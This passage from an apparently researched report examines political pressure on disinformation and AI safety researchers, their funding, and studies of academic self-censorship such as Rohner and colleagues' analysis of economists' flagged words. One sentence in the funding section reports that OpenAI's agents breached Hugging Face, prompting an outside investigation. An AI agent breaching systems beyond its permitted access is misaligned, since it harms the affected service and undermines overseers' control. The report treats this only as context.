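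The dispute can still affect researchers indirectly. Collin Burns reportedly lost his job running the government's AI testing centre because he had worked for Anthropic, so a researcher who hopes to enter government may now hesitate to join the company. In June, export controls led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, so anyone testing those models as an ordinary customer lost access. This could happen again in a later dispute, whether or not officials were thinking of researchers.

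### Who pays for AI safety research

The best-known private funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation linked to effective altruism and formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2017 it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million. It now funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face, so the foundation's money helped make possible an investigation of a leading developer.

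Much more money may come from people who have grown rich from AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects their wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He says this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. The figure covers giving to all causes, and AI safety might get only a small part.

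AI companies do a large share of AI safety research and pay for some outside checks. Governments, particularly Britain's, also pay for some of the outside work.

Private money protects these groups from the grant cancellations that did the most damage to academic disinformation research, but it makes them dependent on their donors. If one large foundation lost interest, or officials frightened it with a tax inquiry, several groups could lose money at once.

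Donations from AI fortunes also create a conflict of interest. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of those companies' valuations. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares could lose money if a researcher found a serious fault in Anthropic's models, or if a campaign to slow AI development succeeded. The conflict therefore gives researchers a reason to go easy on particular companies, but not a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI in general.

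### Concentrated funding and regulatory capture

Critics say a few rich people have paid for what looks like a broad expert consensus. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation in a conservative student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown and describes a network of political committees, philanthropies, research non-profits and advocacy groups. Voters may reasonably want to know when the same donor pays for a study, the campaign that quotes it and the politician who acts on it.

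Personal ties strengthen the suspicion. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety and now works at Anthropic. The adviser calls these connections "the Anthropic knot" in the White House memo.

Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A rich developer can afford testing and paperwork that a new competitor cannot, so it may welcome costly regulation. Anthropic has given critics some reason for this suspicion by circulating its own draft of a federal AI law.

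Robinson replies that effective altruism is about more than AI, and that global health and development has received "much more money" for many years. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the critics' worry about how much of AI safety's money comes from effective altruists. A movement could spend most of its budget on malaria and still be the main funder of a small research field.

The actions of the researchers and their allies are better evidence against the claim that they serve Anthropic. METR has severely criticised the company's risk report, and safety advocates attacked its draft law as too weak. California's law puts little burden on start-ups because its revenue threshold is high. The call to slow down also came from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who compete with Anthropic and with each other.

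A shared funder does not prove co-ordination either. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply to a foundation that shares their fear, and the foundation is more likely to choose them. They can then reach similar conclusions without anyone telling them what to write. Still, researchers who think the danger is overstated may find it harder to get money. Funders could address this by publishing their grants and paying some sceptics to check the main results.

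### The two fields compared

The table applies the seven levers from the start of this comparison to both fields in the United States.

| Lever | Disinformation research | AI safety research outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | Used: agencies cancelled scores of grants | Not known to have been used |
| Demands for information | Used: congressional subpoenas and FTC demands | No known subpoena or civil investigative demand; Cruz asked the Justice Department for records about GovAI |
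| Enforcement and tax status | Used: an FTC investigation and merger settlements that cost NewsGuard customers | Threatened: Cruz's foreign-agent complaint |
| Borders | Used: visa bans and an attempted deportation, until a court suspended the policy | No known case, though some AI researchers fear one |
| Rules on access to data and models | Threatened: trade penalties over EU rules that include researchers' right to data | Used only against a developer, when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models |
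| Control of public institutes | Used: officials closed or shrank the offices that worked with researchers | Used on the government's own testing centre, which outside researchers work with |
| Public denunciation | Used since 2022 | Used since September 2026, mainly against effective altruism and Anthropic |

Political pressure on AI safety researchers outside government has so far been mostly verbal. One reason is that they receive less federal money, so a hostile official has fewer grants to cancel. But a congressional committee could still subpoena them, and the State Department could still refuse them visas.

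Support from both parties probably protects AI safety researchers more. Most of the posts that the Election Integrity Partnership flagged came from the right, which gave Republicans a direct grievance. When AI safety researchers find a dangerous fault, it usually reflects badly on a company, and politicians of either party can use the finding. Hawley did so in September, days before the administration's attacks began. The attacks could weaken this support if Republicans come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, a risk that Forlini also raises.

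The government also needs AI safety research for national security, which gives the field some protection. Shutting down every outside evaluator would deprive the military and intelligence agencies of expertise they want. But that protection is not guaranteed. Disinformation research had a security use too, as the Iranian emails of 2020 showed, and the administration still closed the offices that relied on it.

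AI safety researchers are also harder to accuse of censorship, because they do not usually ask platforms to label people's posts. Cruz and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, have still both linked AI regulation to censorship, and the accusation would be easier to make against someone who studies whether chatbots spread false claims about elections.

Timing may explain part of the difference. The NSF's cancellations came three years after the first public attacks on disinformation research, and after a change of president. In early December 2026, the campaign against effective altruism was less than three months old.

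## How much does pressure change what researchers study and publish?

Cancelled grants are easier to count than ideas researchers quietly drop, because the dropped ideas leave no record. When a field shrinks, it is also hard to tell how much of the decline is due to lost funding and how much to fear. A psychologist who stopped studying false beliefs after the NSF cancelled grants in 2025 may have been afraid, or may just have been unable to pay her assistants. Counting how often papers use certain words is easier, but researchers can change the words they use while still studying the same subject.

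The best studies compare people who faced more pressure with similar people who faced less. The most detailed recent one is about economists.

### Economists and the flagged words

In February 2025, news organisations reported that federal agencies were screening grants and documents for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The published list was unofficial, and using a word on it did not automatically end a grant. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) tested whether economists began to avoid the words anyway, using 28,081 working papers posted between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists often circulate working papers before a journal reviews them, so the posting date is close to the date of writing.

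Many of the 197 listed terms have unrelated meanings in economics. "Equity" can mean shares, and a "race" can be a contest between firms. The researchers used a language model to classify whether flagged words in each abstract referred to gender, race or the environment. They checked its classifications against the subject codes that economists give their own papers. Of the papers it classified as about gender, 35% had the code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3% of other papers.

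They then split American universities at the median by the share of their research spending that comes from the federal government. About 7,600 papers came from teams with at least half their authors at the more dependent universities, 7,400 from other American teams, and 2,900 from British teams.

The comparison between the groups uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that before 2025, 12 in every 100 papers from each American group used a flagged word in one of these contexts, and that afterwards the figure was 11 for the more dependent universities and 13.5 for the others. The first group fell by 1 point and the second rose by 1.5, so the estimated effect is a fall of 2.5 points.

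The method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in academic fashion. It assumes that the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is plausible because they had done so since 2020. But it also removes the effect of any fear that both groups felt equally, so it can miss a nationwide chilling effect.

Those numbers are invented, but the real estimate was also a fall of 2.5 percentage points. Its p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A simpler calculation that pools the years before and after the change gave a fall of 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.025. Over the whole period, 12.1% of papers from the more dependent universities used flagged words in these contexts, so a fall of 2.5 points is about a fifth of their usual share. The fall is relative to the less dependent universities, where the share rose slightly,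 if it changed at all. The total number of such papers in the sample grew to more than 500 a year in 2024 and 2025.

| Comparison by Rohner and colleagues | Change after 2024, in percentage points | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| More dependent and less dependent US universities | −2.7 | Yes |
| More dependent US universities and Britain | −3.0 | No |
| Less dependent US universities and Britain | 0.0 | No |
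| More and less dependent, with each author classed by their own university | −1.2 | No |
| More and less dependent, any flagged word in any context | −0.2 | No |
| More and less dependent, papers about gender or race, whatever words they use | −1.0 | No |
| More and less dependent, papers about the environment, whatever words they use | −0.1 | No |

The British comparison supports the main result, because only the more dependent American universities diverged from Britain. Flagged words did not become less common when counted regardless of context. This does not contradict the main result, because that count includes unrelated uses, such as "equity markets", that researchers had no reason to avoid. But it means the result depends on how the language model classified the abstracts. A measure that doesn't rely on the model, the share of papers that use the words most densely in their full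 text, fell by 2.0 percentage points, which was not significant at the 5% level.

A more serious limit is that the estimate is smaller when authors are classed by their own university. Rohner and colleagues fixed each author's university before the policy changed, whereas authors can choose their teams afterwards. Measured this way, the figure for economists at the more dependent universities fell 3.4 points relative to Britain. The figure for those at less dependent universities fell 2.3 points, although that drop was not significant. American economists may have become more cautious wherever they worked. If so, the comparison within the United States understates the effect, and dependence on federal money explains less of it.

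### Did they change their subjects or only their words?

For the last two rows of the table, the language model read the abstracts again and looked for subjects without using the list. Within the United States, flagged words about the environment fell by 1.0 point, while the share of papers on the subject hardly changed. Economists seem to have kept writing about the environment but dropped the listed words.

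Flagged words are harder to avoid when writing about gender or race, and 85% of earlier papers on those subjects used at least one. Papers mainly about gender, race or the environment accounted for about half of the overall fall, but that half was not statistically significant by itself. There is therefore fairly good evidence that economists used fewer flagged words, but only weak evidence that they did fewer studies on these subjects.

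The researchers think self-censorship explains the fall better than cancelled grants do. Only 17.7% of the American papers acknowledged federal funding. Without those papers, the estimate was still a fall of 2.2 points, but it was no longer statistically significant. Flagged words did not decline further after a university announced a hiring freeze or layoffs because of federal cuts. Controlling for universities that had closed diversity offices or removed such language from their websites made almost no difference.

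This is good evidence that economists were not simply responding to a loss of money. It does not show that they were afraid of punishment, because some may have been trying to stay eligible for future grants. Rohner and colleagues accept that others may have followed advice from administrators. Junior economists, who usually have less job security, did not react more strongly than senior ones.

From March 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required its staff to get "DEI language" removed from grants that did not support DEI activities. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed continuing grants through these reviews, including 5,461 whose summaries had contained a term from a list NIH later used for screening. A year later, 39.7% of those summaries contained none of the listed terms, compared with 0.08% for the previous year.

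The NIH also uses software to read these summaries and report how much it spends on each kind of research. Among projects it had counted as minority health research, almost all those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category. Only 15.7% stayed if the new summary no longer named a racial or ethnic group, even though the projects kept their funding. The official totals would therefore have made the research appear to shrink. Some of it may have shrunk, since reviewers who compared 70 pairs of summaries found that 49 had recast their aims concerning the group. But the summaries alone cannot show whether the scientists changed their work.

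The share of new NIH grants containing a term on the screening list rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, partly because the same scientists used such terms more often. Supporters of the administration can reasonably argue that some scientists had added the words to please earlier funders, and that removing them did little harm.

Scientists had also censored themselves and each other for reasons unrelated to the Trump administration. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys in which right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. Rohner and colleagues measured a change from a starting point that may not have been free of pressure, and they cannot tell how much self-censorship there was before 2025, or in which direction.

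Working papers also don't show pressure from journals, because economists post them before an editor is involved. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes an American journal whose editor asked European authors to tone down a paper on diversity. The editor cited an executive order that did not apply to what journals publish. The authors refused, and a venue outside the United States accepted the paper.

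Hyrynsalmi and colleagues also counted software engineering papers on diversity in Google Scholar. They found about 33,000 for 2025, down 10% from 36,700 for 2024, after several years of growth. These totals are rough, and Google Scholar may not have finished adding papers from late 2025 when they counted. The count also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the fall came from fear, lost grants or fading interest in the topic.

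### Universities' posts about disinformation

The list that Rohner and colleagues used includes "hate speech" and "polarization" but not "misinformation" or "disinformation". Shultz (2025) provides more direct evidence on disinformation research in *The Global Decline of Research Communications in the Disinformation Field*. He searched the X accounts of universities and journals from 27 June 2024 to 30 June 2025 for eight terms, including "disinformation", "fake news", "content moderation" and "polarization". He excluded individual researchers, for their safety, and centres that study only disinformation, because they would have had nothing else to post about.

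The search produced 507 posts: 172 from journals, 63 from public American universities, 122 from private American universities and 150 from foreign universities. Shultz tested for an abrupt change in posting on 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election. Posting by American universities fell at once to between 17% and 23% of its earlier level. The declines at journals and foreign universities were much smaller.

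Shultz attributes the fall to political pressure, but the end of the election campaign could explain much of it. His whole "before" period fell within the campaign, when universities had more reason to post about fake news and polarisation. They would probably have posted less about both after any election. Foreign universities had less reason to follow the American campaign, so their smaller decline also fits this explanation. The fall also came more than two months before Trump took office and five months before the NSF began cancelling grants. Universities could have acted in anticipation, since Congress had already subpoenaed Stanford, but the timing doesn't show whether they posted less out of caution or because they had lost interest.

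Some academics may also have left X, whose owner had campaigned for Trump. Shultz checked for this only by searching the same groups of accounts for words like "cancer" and "diabetes". Posts on health did not fall, and at American universities they nearly doubled, so the universities as a whole had not left X. But posts about disinformation could still have fallen because politics or media departments closed their accounts while medical schools kept posting.

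The American universities also made only 185 of these posts in a year, about one every two days across all their accounts, so a few busy accounts could have produced much of the change. Repeating the search for the months around the 2020 election, and on other social networks, would test both rival explanations. Even then, the posts would show only what press offices chose to publicise, and the researchers may have gone on working as before.

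### What researchers say they have changed

Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reports on an Arizona State University survey of American scientists. Over half had reviewed or adjusted key words in research proposals since January 2025 because they feared consequences for their work or career. Almost half had reframed a topic, and more than a third had given up plans for at least one project. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, apparently using the same survey, puts the last two figures at 47% and 36% and calls the sample representative. It argues that self-censorship also spreads between colleagues, because each person who backs down makes silence look normal.

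Those figures are much larger than the effect in economics, but they measure something different. A scientist who changed one word in one proposal counts the same as one who rewrote everything. Scientists also normally review key words when they apply for funding, even when there is little political pressure.

State governments have put pressure on researchers too. By late 2025, 21 states had laws limiting what universities may teach about subjects such as race and gender. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports on a survey of 4,003 academics that autumn. In the states with such laws, 29% had avoided some research topic because of state law or policy in the past five years, compared with 20% nationally. By comparison, 8% had lost a federal grant in 2025.

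Only about 3% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and those with a complaint were probably more likely to do so, so the true shares could be much lower. The differences between fields are more convincing. Education and nursing researchers were more likely than social scientists to have avoided a topic, and mathematicians were much less likely. Laws about race and gender would explain that pattern better than general anger at politicians would.

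Neither survey has separate results for disinformation researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed people close to that field, with a sample of nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, according to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*. The survey's main findings concern money, data and threats, not dropped topics. The Coalition members' sworn statements in its visa lawsuit mostly describe cancelled travel and withdrawn names. In one insider's account, published in a medical journal, Chou (2026), who works on health misinformation, writes that censorship at the NIH has "increased and become normalized".

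Threats do not always change what people study or publish. Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, ran a pilot survey of journalists and security researchers. Security researchers look for flaws in software, much as outside testers look for flaws in AI models. Three-quarters of respondents had received a threat because of their work, and half had received a legal threat. Most did not retract or change what they were doing, but people who had given up the work would have been less likely to take part.

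### The 2003 list of NIH grants

The clearest evidence separating the effects of fear from those of lost funding comes from an older dispute over NIH grants. In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey, a Republican, proposed an amendment to cancel five grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected it by two votes. That October a congressional employee mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, which a conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and cancelled none.

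Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and then surveyed all 162. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from their NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often advised such changes. Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four people changed jobs or left the country because of the dispute.

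Nobody had lost a grant, so lost funding cannot explain these changes. But Kempner had no comparison group and asked people to recall two to three years later why they had acted. Scientists upset by the dispute may also have been more likely to reply. If none of the 80 who did not reply had dropped a study, the share who dropped one would be about 9% instead of 17%. Some scientists became more determined, and 10% said they felt proud to be on the list, though people in that group also censored themselves.

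### The investigations of scientists with ties to China

In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of American technology that led to charges against more than two dozen academics. That year the NIH also began investigating scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. The government had a legitimate reason to ask, because grant applicants must disclose such support. By July 2021 the NIH had investigated at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases involved China.

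*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) also used difference-in-differences, comparing 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group's publications fell by 2.1% relative to the second's, and citations of its work fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, although COVID-19 may have affected the later years.

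The known investigations covered about 0.6% of the scientists in the first group. If these scientists were about as productive as the rest, the fall in papers would be more than three times what they could explain even if they had all stopped publishing. So the investigations seem to have also affected many scientists who weren't investigated. Fear was only part of the reason. In 12 interviews, scientists also mentioned reduced NIH funding and the loss of Chinese students and collaborators.

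Researchers of Chinese origin had particular reason to worry. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) found widespread fear among them about routine academic work. *Presumed Competent*, a review of research on Asian Americans' careers, reports that these researchers became less likely to apply for federal grants.

### What carries over to disinformation and AI safety research

Judging by the earlier episodes, pressure has probably changed some disinformation research, because disinformation researchers have faced lost grants, investigations and immigration threats together. The size of the effect on economists is not a reliable guide, since most of them had no federal grant to lose, while many disinformation researchers depended on one. Disinformation researchers' losses are probably larger, but more of those losses will be due to lost funding.

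Changing a proposal's wording may also protect disinformation researchers less. Xie and colleagues distinguish between officials who object to a word and officials who object to the people a project studies. Rewriting the summary does not help in the second case. They found that the NIH terminated grants naming sexual and gender minorities far more often than others. Under its April 2025 policy, the NSF similarly rejects the purpose of combating misinformation, not just the term. A new title might get a project past a keyword search, but an official who reads the proposal might still reject it.

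For AI safety researchers outside government, the 2003 dispute is the closest precedent. Officials have denounced a movement that funds many of these researchers but have not cancelled their grants. If the researchers react as the NIH scientists did, they will first change their wording and avoid certain associations, and a smaller number will drop projects. But the NIH scientists wanted more money from the agency under attack, whereas AI safety researchers mostly rely on private donors. They have less reason to please Washington unless they need a visa, want a government job or hope to influence federal policy. The findings on China are relevant to those who work with Chinese colleagues.

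### How to measure a chill in AI safety research

None of these studies covered AI safety research. A study begun now would find little, because the broader campaign against effective altruism began only in September 2026 and many papers written since then have not yet been published. Before that, only individual officials had criticised the movement.

A useful study could collect AI safety papers posted from 2024 to the end of 2027. It would group American researchers by how exposed they were to pressure before September 2026, for example by whether they had federal grants or money from donors linked to effective altruism. British researchers could serve as a second comparison, though an imperfect one, since some share donors with the Americans.

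The study should measure the share of papers that examine a loss of human control, criticise a named American company's model or recommend regulation. Raw counts would mislead, because a fast-growing field can publish more papers even while its members avoid certain subjects. Readers who do not know the authors or dates should classify the papers by subject, so that a change in vocabulary is not mistaken for a change in research. The researchers running the study should publish their categories in advance, so that they cannot select only those whose share happens to fall.

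Sample size would be a problem. Rohner and colleagues had about 15,000 American papers, and their main estimate still had a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. With a tenth as many papers, the margin would be more than seven points, too wide to detect a fall as large as the one in economics. AI companies also put pressure on researchers, and if they tightened access to their models in the same months, researchers could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of politics.

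It would also help to survey the same researchers confidentially each year, starting soon, using Kempner's questions and including people who leave the field. Large donors could let an outside team compare the proposals they received before and after September 2026, including any that applicants withdrew or rewrote. Those files would record some of the projects that never became papers.
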